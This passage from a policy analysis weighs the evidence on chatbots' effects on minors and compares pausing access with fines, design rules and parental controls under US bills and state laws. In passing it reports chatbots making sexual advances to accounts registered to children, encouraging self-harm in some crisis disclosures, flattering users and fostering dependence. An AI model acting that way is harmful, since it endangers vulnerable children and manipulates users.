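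Others made "comfort bots" for exams, breakups and period pain, often based on a character they already loved. One user wrote that a character had offered reassurance and suggested talking to a friend at school. Some minors used characters to think about who they were, making copies of themselves, a trio of "fake friends" who left the user out, and a "closeted transgender therapist". Blake and colleagues argue that young people can use such characters to rehearse an identity or work through a bad experience. The posts show that minors use them with that intention, but not whether it works.

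Minors also complained, often about unwanted romance. One user played a 16-year-old seeking comfort from a foster father character, who kept trying to touch her. Another said that characters playing a sibling kept turning the story into a romance. These accounts come from users, not testers, so they support the ParentsTogether audit's finding that adult characters made sexual advances to accounts registered to children.

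Discord attracts enthusiasts, and a teenager who had become frightened or dependent might not say so in a public channel. Blake and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify ages or watch anyone use the product. Blake designs creative technology for young people and acknowledges being more sensitive to play and creativity because of this background. The study is good evidence that minors use Character.AI for many purposes, but weak evidence of how common each purpose is.

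*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) relates use of Character.AI to well-being, though among its users in general rather than minors. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being overall, but those who used them for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them heavily or disclosed a lot about themselves. Measuring only screen time would have missed this difference.

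### Following people over time

A longitudinal study questions the same people at least twice, so researchers can test whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use, or the reverse. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* calls such evidence on adolescents especially limited and describes one study, from China. In that study, adolescents with more anxiety and depression later became more dependent on AI, but those who were more dependent on AI did not later become more anxious or depressed.

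That result favours the view that distress comes first. However, it comes from one study in one country, which measured dependence on AI rather than whether participants had a companion chatbot. Blake and colleagues also point out that research in this field often lumps chatbots together with voice assistants and robots.

Studies of adults are less reassuring. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), talking to chatbots did not make them less lonely. The researchers also tracked major life events, since these could make people both lonelier and more likely to turn to a chatbot.

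*Living with AI Companions* (2026) used two rounds of data from Character.AI users. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. This is close to what the clinicians fear for children in their open letter. But some people might have kept chatting because they were already drifting away from their friends, and two rounds of data can't fully rule that out.

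The Chinese and Western findings don't necessarily conflict. Distress could lead a teenager to a chatbot, and prolonged use could then reduce contact with friends without a measurable rise in anxiety or depression. Testing this would require surveying the same adolescents several times, with separate questions about chatbot use for companionship, chatbot use for homework, and time spent with friends.

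### Randomised trials

Minors who choose to use chatbots may already differ from those who don't. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning chatbot use at random, but no published trial appears to have done this with minors over weeks of ordinary use of ChatGPT, Character.AI or a similar product.

Researchers have run trials with young people on chatbots that serve as health interventions. Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, searched eight databases for randomised trials with adolescents and young adults to see whether chatbots relieved distress or encouraged healthy behaviour. A programme that delivers set exercises under a researcher's supervision has little in common with a companion chatbot that plays a boyfriend late at night. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on both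 kinds of product, considers the evidence that structured therapy chatbots reduce symptoms stronger, but specific to those chatbots. For companion chatbots, it found more interviews and observational studies than trials.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which researchers assigned 183 participants either to chat with an AI companion every day or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the view that companion chatbots hook whoever tries them. It is weaker evidence about heavy users, who choose their own characters and keep going because they want to. Character.AI's users spend an average of 75 minutes a day on the service, according to Blake and colleagues.

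Evidence from adults mostly shows which effects are possible in minors. If sustained companionship with a chatbot can reduce an adult's contact with other people, there is no obvious reason why a 15-year-old would be immune. The size of the effect could differ a lot. Adults often have a partner, colleagues and old friends, whereas an adolescent is still learning how to make friends and might lose more by practising less. But teenagers see classmates five days a week even if they find a chatbot more appealing, while many adults don't have regular company they can count on.

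### An experiment with 11- to 15-year-olds

Kim and colleagues' study comes closest to a controlled test with minors, although no participant talked to a chatbot. They recruited 284 children aged 11 to 15 in the United States, each with a parent. Parents and children all read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. In the "relational" version, the chatbot wrote as if it had feelings, with lines such as "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the "transparent" version, it gave similar advice but stated that AI has no feelings.

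Two thirds of the children who expressed a preference or liked both equally chose the relational chatbot, and 14% chose the transparent one. Parents were twice as likely as children to choose the transparent one for their child (29%). On a five-point scale, children rated their emotional closeness to the relational chatbot at 3.62 and to the transparent one at 2.83. They also found the relational chatbot more human-like and trusted it more. A change of wording in fewer than 200 words produced these differences, so how a chatbot talks about itself affects how children see it.

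Kim and colleagues also conclude that children found the two equally helpful, which would suggest that a company could remove the pretence of feeling without making its chatbot seem less helpful. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because the average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 and 3.88, a wider gap than for trust. The difference was not statistically significant in a model that adjusted for background characteristics, but that is not good evidence that there was no difference.

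The most quoted result about vulnerable children is that those who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships, more stress and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. The scores differ slightly from what the abstract suggests, because the anxiety gap comes mostly from low anxiety among children who preferred the transparent chatbot. They averaged 44.9 on a scale where the average for American children is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, and there were only about 35 of them. Children who preferred the relational chatbot averaged 51.3. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups. The concern has some support, since children who preferred the relational chatbot had somewhat more stress than average and somewhat poorer family relationships. But most children preferred the relational chatbot, so that preference would be a poor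 way to identify a troubled child.

### Homework, advice and care

Researchers have not measured the benefits any better than the harms. Homework is among the most familiar uses, but much of the evidence about it comes from students' own accounts. Teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France told the Digital Wellness Lab (2026) that AI both supports and interferes with their learning.

Classroom studies show how AI can interfere with learning. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, reviewed 100 empirical studies of AI and people under 18. The studies covered AI in schools, homes and public services, not only chatbots. In some, children copied generated stories or asked for a complete answer before attempting the problem. Classmates used AI answers to dismiss one another's ideas, and quieter students asked their teachers even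 fewer questions.

Those observations don't show the net effect on learning, because the review set out to collect risks and safeguards, not gains. Blake and colleagues cite a survey in which up to 19% of young people had used AI to write a story, including some who said they did not usually enjoy writing. Several of the minors on Discord believed that role-play had improved their writing, and they may be right, but nobody compared their work before and after.

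Advice is a more distinctive benefit, because a chatbot can answer questions that a teenager would be embarrassed to ask an adult. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) describes a poll, commissioned by the French privacy regulator and an insurer, of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly half of respondents had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. More found it easy to talk to friends (68%) or parents (61%), but a large minority did not find their parents easy to talk to.

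A survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organization, found something similar. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed had an AI companion, and Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. A chatbot that is easy to confide in may still give bad advice, as the audits of eating-disorder and drug questions showed. But for teenagers who would otherwise ask nobody, using a chatbot should be compared with staying silent or searching the web, and no study of minors has done this.

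The same difficulty affects the case for using chatbots in place of clinicians. Of the American adolescents who had a major depressive episode, 40% received no mental health care. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a chatbot built for mental health support. By ten weeks, their symptoms had fallen considerably (0.93 standard deviations for depression and 0.79 for anxiety), and their loneliness had also improved.

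The pilot had no comparison group, and people who seek help when they feel at their worst often improve anyway. Most participants (57%) were in the group that did not respond. Some of the researchers are affiliated with the company Slingshot AI. Even if a proper trial confirmed the benefit, the finding would apply to a purpose-built product whose safeguards clinicians had checked, not to ChatGPT or a Character.AI therapist that another teenager wrote.

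### All minors, younger children and adolescents in distress

Nobody has measured the average effect of chatbots on minors. A large and rapid harm to most users seems unlikely, given how many teenagers use chatbots and how many of them report ordinary friendships. Much emotional use is also occasional. Blake and colleagues cite a Danish study in which 82% of the high-school students who used AI for social support did so only a couple of times a month. Existing studies could easily have missed a modest average harm or benefit. The court cases still matter because a rare but severe harm would barely change an average.

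Researchers also don't know how much safeguards help. Saha and colleagues matched each risk in the 100 studies they reviewed with the protections proposed for it. Most of the protections had only been proposed, few had been built, and fewer still had been evaluated. The evaluations often measured whether a component worked, such as a filter's accuracy, rather than whether fewer children were harmed. A company could therefore meet every technical target in its safety plan without anyone knowing how the plan affected young users.

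Evidence on younger children is thinner still. Gallup's youngest respondents were 15, and Kim and colleagues' youngest were 11. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, younger children trusted the relational chatbot slightly more than older ones did, but age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. Younger children also liked the transparent chatbot more and found it more helpful, so they may just have rated more generously. The classroom findings about copied work and quieter students apply more directly to this group. The case for treating a 9-year-old differently from a 16-year-old rests more on general knowledge of child development than on studies of children using chatbots.

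The evidence is most worrying, and hardest to interpret, for adolescents already in distress. The Chinese longitudinal study and the surveys suggest that they are more likely than others to turn to a chatbot for support. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study of students who used a companion chatbot, 90% of whom were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. It suggests that the chatbot may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. However, the high rate of loneliness shows only who uses the chatbot, and a product that left lonely students worse off could attract the same users.

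Chatbots could help or harm suicidal adolescents more than other young users. A reply might persuade a suicidal 15-year-old to wake a parent, or it might help the child hide the danger. Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers assign suicidal teenagers to a commercial chatbot that misses clear disclosures of a crisis, so the best available evidence would probably come from the companies. They could let independent researchers compare what happened to distressed users before and after a safeguard changed.

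## The arguments for and against pausing access

Officials have to decide about a pause before researchers can settle how chatbots affect minors. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court in September 2026 for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT while the state's lawsuit continues. A pause could protect some children from serious harm and take useful help away from others. Supporters and opponents disagree about which group matters more and who should have to prove their case.

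### Bans as product recalls

*From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief by the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026), makes the most developed argument for a pause. American law requires drug and medical device companies to prove that a product is safe before they sell it, and regulators can order an unsafe one off the market. Bernstein argues that companion chatbots also damage health because they lack guardrails, their design fosters dependence, and they may displace the friendships in which children learn social skills. She thinks these effects should matter more than the fact that the makers don't intend the chatbots as medical products. She concludes that companion chatbots should come off the market for minors until their makers prove them safe, and that several bills described as bans would do this.

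Bernstein also thinks a recall power would solve a competition problem. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering and less absorbing may lose users to rivals, so no company wants to go first. A common safety standard would remove that disadvantage. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, and she thinks companies act mainly because they know a regulator could force them to. No American agency has this power over companion chatbots. She suggests giving it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Trade Commission or a new body.

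The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejects comparisons between chatbots and dangerous products. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) points out that alcohol and tobacco harm children whatever the brand, whereas chatbots differ from one another. This is a good objection to closing every companion chatbot to everyone under 18, but a poor one to recalling particular chatbots, because a safety agency can recall one model of car seat and leave the others on sale.

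Bernstein's claim that companion chatbots "demonstrably harm public health" is easier to dispute. Audits and court records support her point that guardrails are missing, but the evidence of harm to children's social development is mostly indirect.

The bills are also less like recalls than Bernstein suggests. Senator Hawley says his GUARD Act does not ban children from chatbots, while ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* calls it a ban that cuts parents out. Under the bill, a company could readmit minors by redesigning its product so that it no longer simulated a relationship, which is the kind of change Bernstein has in mind, but not by proving that the existing companion was harmless. Her description better fits a New York bill, S9051, which lists features considered unsafe for minors, such as emotional appeals. A company could remove those features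 and readmit minors.

### What would count as a repair

Suppose the buckle on a child's car seat opens in a crash. An engineer can reproduce the fault, which affects every seat in the batch and endangers any child who uses one. The manufacturer fits a stronger buckle and repeats the crash test, and parents can then use the seats again.

Chatbot failures are harder to identify. JCOTS notes that even developers don't know in advance how a chatbot will answer a prompt, and much depends on the user. The commission describes a study of more than 390,000 chatbot messages from 19 people who said that extended chatbot use had done them severe psychological harm. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. Chatbots often responded better to the single explicit messages in Common Sense Media's tests.

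Legislators can set a condition that no company could meet. HB 635, one of the two bills that prompted the Virginia study, would have barred minors from companion chatbots that were "capable of" encouraging self-harm, violence or drug use. Any large language model is probably capable of that at some very low rate, so the bill, read literally, would have kept minors out however much a company improved its product.

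Drugs are a closer comparison than car seats. They harm some patients and not others, and regulators approve them when trials show that the benefits outweigh the risks for a defined group. A first refusal is often temporary. Bernstein reports that over a third of drug applications to the FDA receive a letter asking the company to correct deficiencies, and that most companies that resubmit are eventually approved.

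Under this approach, a chatbot would count as "fixed" when its rate of specified failures fell below a stated limit. One candidate is Common Sense Media's 95% standard for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis. Any such limit would allow some failures. If minors made 20,000 of these disclosures to a service in a month, a chatbot that just met the standard would miss 1,000. A regulator would have to defend that number to parents, which may be why campaigners prefer to ask for "safe" products without specifying an acceptable failure rate.

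Bernstein's three kinds of harm would also take very different amounts of time to test. An auditor could check the guardrails again within weeks. Some features that foster dependence, such as a character that begs the user not to leave, are easy to identify. Flattery is harder to identify because, as ITIF observes, users may disagree about whether "please" and "thank you" are polite or sycophantic.

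Before minors regain access, Bernstein wants companies to demonstrate that their chatbots do not disrupt social development. Demonstrating this would take years. The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would commission a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, and a study of friendship would probably take as long. A 14-year-old who lost access at the start would be an adult by the end. Companies would also struggle to gather the evidence with no minors using their products, unless the regulator permitted trials with consenting families. Bernstein does allow limited testing, without which her third condition would turn a pause into a permanent ban.

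Carmakers now make some recalls easier by sending a remote update "over the air", and Bernstein proposes the same for chatbots. But drivers keep their cars during such a recall, so her example supports repairing a chatbot while minors go on using it. It supports a pause only when the fault is too dangerous to leave until the update arrives, or when the company has no update to offer.

A company can also undo a remote fix as easily as apply one. Bernstein would therefore require monitoring and incident reports for as long as the product is in use. She expects companies to complain about the burden, and replies that they already collect this data for advertising and model training.

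### Who should have to prove what

NCOSE and Bernstein want the maker to carry the burden of proof. The company knows the product best, profits from it and can test it before release, while a child can't judge the risk or meaningfully consent to it. So if nobody knows whether the product is safe, the company should hold it back. Bernstein writes that until someone acts, "the entire population of users serves as the test population". 5Rights Foundation's *Children are not test subjects* makes a similar point in its title and calls for holding companies accountable for AI systems that affect children. JCOTS, citing evidence given to the British government, adds that documented harm to individuals has historically been enough to force changes to other unsafe products.

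Opponents reply that this standard is one-sided because it does not require supporters of a pause to prove that the pause itself is safe, although it could also hurt someone. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, argues in *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* that supporters of bans focus on a few worst cases and leave out the benefits to young people. ITIF warns that legislators who act without enough data may destroy those benefits.

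JCOTS takes seriously both the risk that harm may accumulate while legislators wait for better evidence and the risk that an untested policy may have unforeseen consequences. It seems fairest to divide the burden of proof according to what each side can find out. OpenAI can show how often its parental alerts work, and if it refuses, officials have good reason to assume that they rarely do. It can't show that ChatGPT will leave a generation's friendships unaffected, and an official who demanded that proof would in effect have already decided against the product.

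Supporters of a pause also argue that companies' past promises to protect children achieved little, so a new promise is no reason to let minors keep using a product. JCOTS concludes that voluntary commitments "have been largely ineffective at addressing harms". Its evidence comes mainly from social media. Researchers and journalists repeatedly found that safety features did not work as intended, whistleblowers told Congress that companies had wilfully disregarded child safety, and New Mexico won a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about safety. The commission has less evidence about chatbot companies, but it reports a lack of follow-through there too.

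ITIF has more confidence in industry standards and points to recent measures, such as Meta's requirement that a parent approve a teenager's access to AI characters. JCOTS concludes from such measures that safeguards are technically feasible, so a government could require them. It recommends binding design rules and does not recommend a pause. That position is reasonable, because a poor record of keeping voluntary promises is mainly a reason to make them compulsory. It becomes a reason to pause minors' access if binding rules would come too late or the company would ignore them.

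A pause may also get a company to fix a fault when a fine would not. Suppose the repair costs $40 million and the fine for leaving the fault in place is $10 million. A company that cares only about money will pay the fine. If it loses its young users instead, its losses grow every day until it makes the repair. SB 796, the other Virginia bill, set a maximum penalty of $50,000 per violation and counted each day separately. A violation that lasted a year would cost up to about $18 million, which a very large company could treat as a running expense.

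But a company can also respond by giving up on minors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expects the amended GUARD Act to have this effect on some small developers. They would block younger users or drop conversational features because they can't risk fines of up to $250,000 per violation. A company facing a pause has the same reason to give up on minors if they bring in little revenue and the repair is expensive. Minors would then lose the product, and the company would not fix it. The threat of a pause should work best on companies that badly want young users back, perhaps because they hope to keep them as adult customers.

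### What minors might lose

ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (November 2025) argues that companion chatbots give some young people support at any hour, patient tutoring and a safe place to try out parts of their personality. A ban takes these away from every minor, including those the product never harmed, so it may do more harm than good. R Street cites a Pew poll in which more teenagers said AI had a positive effect on their lives than a negative one. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) says minors would miss out on uses such as tutoring and foreign-language practice.

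How much minors would lose depends on the scope of the restriction. EFF warned in April 2026 that the GUARD Act's original definitions could stop a high-school student from asking a homework tool about algebra. Lawmakers then narrowed the bill, and a month later EFF acknowledged that the change met some of its broadest concerns. Bernstein says the bans she supports would not cover customer-service and travel chatbots. The loss of tutoring is therefore a strong objection to closing ChatGPT to minors, as Florida asks, but a weak one to closing an app that offers only simulated romantic partners. ITIF also cites the support that "safe" companions can provide, while campaigners for a pause say nobody has shown these products to be safe.

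Isolated teenagers are a harder case. EFF imagines a family that decides a chatbot is helping a lonely teenager practise talking to people. According to JCOTS, nearly 40% of the teenagers who used AI companions in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey said they had applied skills in real life that they had practised with the chatbot. ITIF says that more than half of rural America is short of mental health professionals, so a teenager there who loses a chatbot may have nobody to turn to instead.

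Bernstein replies that young people with weak social skills are the most likely to retreat into chatbots and the least likely to seek the human company they need. Yet in a footnote she cites a study of students who used Replika, 3% of whom said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports from a small share of users, but supporters of a pause should not dismiss them, since they also rely on rare and severe cases.

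Suddenly ending access could also cause distress. Bernstein mentions adults who were very upset when an update changed their companion's personality, and she uses this to argue for acting before more children become attached. The risk of distress is also a reason to give children who are already attached notice and other help before their access ends.

If a pause covers only some services, teenagers might also move to less safe ones, since a minor can open an account elsewhere within minutes. JCOTS describes a 2025 study that simulated adolescent health crises on 25 popular chatbots. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. They referred the user to a specific source of help in 73.3% of cases, compared with 11.1% for companion chatbots.

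Suppose ChatGPT closed to minors and 30 teenagers in crisis turned to companion apps. At those rates, about seven would get an appropriate reply, compared with at least 24 if they had used a general-purpose chatbot. Other teenagers might talk to a parent instead and could be better off. The net effect depends on how many teenagers move and where they go, which officials could measure only after a pause began.

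Bernstein proposes covering competing products together and enforcing the rule through distributors. Apple and Google could remove non-compliant apps from their American app stores, wherever the developer is based, and payment companies could refuse to serve them, as they have done with online gambling. This would make the apps harder to find, though a determined teenager could still reach a chatbot through a website.

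Civil-liberties groups object that a service can only exclude minors if it checks everyone's age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation expects many services to collect identity documents, financial records or face scans, which hackers could steal. It also notes that millions of people lack current identification. Adults would lose privacy and anonymity too. However, a rule that only turned off role-play for under-18s would also need age checks. The objection therefore supports protections for users of every age over either a pause or a feature restriction for minors.

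A pause could also limit children's access to information. ITIF notes that young people ask chatbots about sexuality, health and relationships when they don't feel able to ask at home. They could still ask a general-purpose chatbot if the pause covered only companion products, but if it covered general-purpose chatbots too, they would have to rely on search engines, helplines or friends.

ITIF also accuses legislators of reusing failed social media rules, which children often get round. JCOTS concludes from the same history that governments acted too slowly. Child-rights organizations partly agree with each side. According to Geo News' *Rein in social media not children, say over 130 groups and experts* (2026), the signatories of a letter to the European Union opposed social media bans and wanted companies to make their platforms safe before children use them, which is close to what Bernstein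 demands.

UNICEF's *Age restrictions alone won't keep children safe online* (2025) warns that social media bans "may even backfire", but UNICEF also recommends clear age limits for AI systems, according to Privacy International's *Beyond algorithms*. Dittmer, Candia and Dhman write for Amnesty International in *Children's Digital Rights Need More Than a False Promise of Safety* (2026) that governments are making these decisions with almost no input from children. Officials considering a pause could easily ask teenagers what they use a chatbot for and where they would go without it.

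### A pause compared with other remedies

Officials have several alternatives to a pause. The choice depends on how severe the harm is, whether it can be undone, how soon the company could fix the product, and how many minors benefit from it in the meantime.

| Remedy | Harm | Repair | Minors who benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Severe and irreversible | Possible within months, with a clear test | Few, or most have a good substitute |
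| Fine | Moderate and reversible | Quick, and cheaper than the fine | Many |
| Liability to injured families | Severe but rare | Unknown to regulators; the company must find it | Many |
| Mandatory design rules | Common, with a known cause | Known, and open to every company | Many |
| Parental controls | Mild, or different for each child | A change of settings is enough | Many, but not all |
| Warnings | Mild and easy to avoid | None needed | Nearly all |

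Weiner (2026), in *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, regards large civil penalties and data-privacy law as the immediate way to change companies' business models. Fines let minors keep their access, but someone has to bring a case to impose them, and JCOTS warns that state attorneys general often lack the staff to do so.

Liability relies on families to sue. It is useful when regulators don't know what is wrong with a product, because it gives the company a financial reason to look for the fault. Juries sometimes accept that a design injured a child, as a California jury did in March 2026 when it found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and the Raines were still waiting for a verdict more than 15 months after they sued OpenAI.

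Mandatory design rules are the strongest alternative to a pause. The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026) describes a law that requires age checks and restricts the features available to under-18s. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, supports a federal bill that would forbid advertising to minors in chatbots, training on minors' data, and manipulative features that maximize engagement. JCOTS would keep romantic and sexual functions off by default for minors and stop chatbots from retaining their data between chats.

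Design rules help most when legislators know which feature causes harm. JCOTS concedes that there is little evidence that particular features cause harm across the population, so some rules may remove harmless features and miss dangerous ones. Design rules can also be combined with a pause. The rules would specify what a company must fix, which Bernstein's proposal leaves vague, and a company that kept breaking them would lose its young users until it complied.

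ITIF and R Street favour parental controls, which can be adjusted for each child, because a parent knows whether a particular 15-year-old is mature or fragile. Bernstein answers that minors routinely get round such controls and that companies have little incentive to enforce them. JCOTS adds that parents already have to manage different settings on many products. The controls do least for a child whose parents are absent or hostile. ITIF itself worries about laws that would make companies keep logs of children's conversations. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, EFF's Mullin (2026) objects even to parental controls when the law imposes them.

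Warnings take almost no effort to add and don't restrict what users can do, which is probably why nearly every chatbot bill includes them. ITIF expects users to ignore them, as they ignore cookie banners. A lonely 13-year-old may well know that a character is not human without being reminded every half hour.

Two of the failures that auditors found show how these conditions can lead to different remedies. There is a good case for a pause at Character.AI, where adult characters made sexual advances to accounts registered to children. The possible harm was grave and lasting, an auditor could have repeated the test within weeks of a repair, and the Pew figures in JCOTS show that only 9% of American teenagers used the service.

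The missing parental alerts on ChatGPT could also lead to a death, but 59% of teenagers use it, many of them for schoolwork. OpenAI could repair the alerts while those students kept using it. A large enough daily fine, or a restriction on emotional conversations until the alerts worked, would put pressure on the company without taking away help with schoolwork.

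## Choosing which chatbots, features and ages to restrict

Restrictions on minors' use of chatbots can range from switching off romantic role-play to barring everyone under 18 from every chatbot service. Narrower restrictions let teenagers keep using more of the product but leave them exposed to more of its risks. California and New York have mostly chosen to remove features, while the leading bill in the US Senate would bar minors from companion chatbots altogether.

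### Removing features

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lists 14 kinds of behaviour towards children that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent in a companion chatbot. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a law on 28 October that bans 12 "unsafe" features for minors, listed in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). Both laws still allow under-18s to use chatbots.

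Romantic role-play is an obvious candidate for removal, because adult characters made sexual advances in the ParentsTogether audit and minors on Discord complained of unwanted romance. California's list includes "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". New York bans sexually explicit output and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user.

Removing romance would take away much of what people use character chatbots for. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected users' descriptions of 5.76 million Character.AI characters and analysed 2,468 of them, 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random. They also read 2,078 Reddit posts. Many users wanted intimate role-play, often with a young man who had power over them, in plots like those of romantic fiction. Others wanted to build a story in a fantasy world.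 Some complained that characters turned sexual or violent too readily, and others that they weren't sexual enough.

The study doesn't show how many of these users were minors, and a character's description shows how its creator wanted it to behave, not necessarily how it did. The study does suggest that a filter for explicit words would miss a lot, since a story about a controlling boyfriend may not contain any. Character.AI's keyword filter also let through a character described as a "pedophile", and the character was still on the site several months after the researchers reported it.

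Both states also forbid chatbots from telling a child that the chatbot is human or has emotions. Kim and colleagues' experiment supports this rule, since children felt closer to a chatbot that wrote as if it had feelings. New York goes further and bans output suggesting that the chatbot is "a real or fictional individual or character" that is human, is alive or has human emotions. Read literally, that would stop a pupil from interviewing a chatbot playing Lady Macbeth for an English essay, and would rule out most of the role-play that minors used for jokes and stories.

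Memory makes a chatbot more useful as a tutor and more like a friend. Adam's Law requires it to be off by default. New York's law bars a chatbot from using anything about a minor's health, well-being or personal life that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This could be dangerous if, for example, a 15-year-old mentions a plan for suicide on Monday evening and asks about painkillers on Tuesday, because the New York text appears to forbid the chatbot from connecting the two. California avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory.

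Companies can also keep children talking through notifications, flattery and questions. Adam's Law switches off push notifications and limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. The average Character.AI user spends 75 minutes a day on the service, so the daily limit would mainly affect heavy users. It applies to each company separately, so a teenager who reaches it on one company's service could continue on another's. The limit has no exception for homework, though a parent can raise it.

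New York bans all flattery and any output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion, whereas California's list covers only praise that is excessive for the context. New York's ban could therefore cover a chatbot's answer to a pupil who asks whether her poem is any good, since the answer would be an opinion and might include praise. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

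In California, a company that has taken reasonable measures should have a defence if its chatbot gives one bad reply. In New York, a feature counts as unsafe if it produces banned output "at any point" in an interaction. No language model behaves perfectly, so every large service will probably break New York's law sometimes, and the attorney general will have to choose which failures to pursue.

### Requiring a parent's consent

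Parental consent lets an adult who knows the child decide whether that child may use a chatbot. Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act, introduced in September 2025, would require parental consent before a minor used a companion chatbot. The Cruz–Schatz CHATBOT Act relies on family accounts instead. Another bill, proposed by Husted and Senator Andy Kim in July 2026, would combine parental safeguards with a ban on romantic interactions, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, a Senate bill from the same summer that also aims to give parents more power.

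A parental consent rule makes secret use harder if the company can tell a parent from an older sibling. It doesn't change the chatbot, so a child whose parent agrees can still talk to the same characters. It may also exclude teenagers who have good reasons for wanting privacy. For example, a 15-year-old who is afraid to tell his parents he is gay would need their permission before he could talk to a chatbot about it.

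Under Adam's Law, a child can use a chatbot without a parent's permission, but memory, notifications and time limits stay at their protective settings unless a parent with a linked account changes them. This seems better than requiring parents to consent to access, because a child whose parents take no interest keeps both the chatbot and the protections.

The law's provisions on parental alerts are weaker than some reports suggest. Under the law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must notify a parent only if it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed, and then only if notification is practicable. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes instead that companies will have to alert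 parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

### Barring minors from companion chatbots

The GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions even with their parents' approval. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, a result Senator Hawley's office announced as unanimous in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The amended text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would take effect 180 days after enactment. Companies would then have to freeze every existing companion account until its user proved they were an adult.

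A ban could prevent harms that nobody knows how to test for, such as minors gradually getting less practice at making friends. Regulators also wouldn't have to grade thousands of chatbot replies. Minors who moved from a companion to a general-purpose chatbot might get better help in a crisis, judging by the simulated emergencies that Virginia's technology commission described.

Barring minors from companion chatbots would also affect those who use characters harmlessly, including the teenagers on Discord who wrote fiction with them. EFF gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up a persistent AI storyteller for a younger child. If the storyteller counted as a companion, the company would have to refuse that child an account. A restriction on romantic features alone could let the child keep using it for bedtime stories.

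### Barring minors from every chatbot

None of these American laws and bills would ban minors from every chatbot. A total ban would stop a teenager from moving a romantic role-play from Character.AI to ChatGPT, but it would also end much ordinary use, including help with schoolwork.

Legislators would still have to define a chatbot. The GUARD Act's definition covers any service that accepts open-ended questions and generates answers that are not fully predetermined, except services confined to a narrow purpose. The original bill required age checks for all such products. The committee limited the checks to companion chatbots, the only kind the ban covers, but general-purpose chatbots would still have to disclose that they are AI and not licensed professionals. The bill would also make it a crime, punishable by fines of up to $250,000, to offer the public any chatbot while knowing or recklessly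 ignoring that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to suicide, self-harm or violence.

### The laws and bills in December 2026

Newsom signed California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025. Adam's Law uses the same definition of a companion chatbot (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025).

| Measure | Products | Age | Main duty | Exceptions | Maximum penalty | Status |
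|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, US Senate | AI companions; disclosures and criminal offences for all chatbots | Under 18 | Verify ages and exclude minors | Chatbots limited to a narrow purpose | $250,000 per violation | Passed committee in April 2026; not law |
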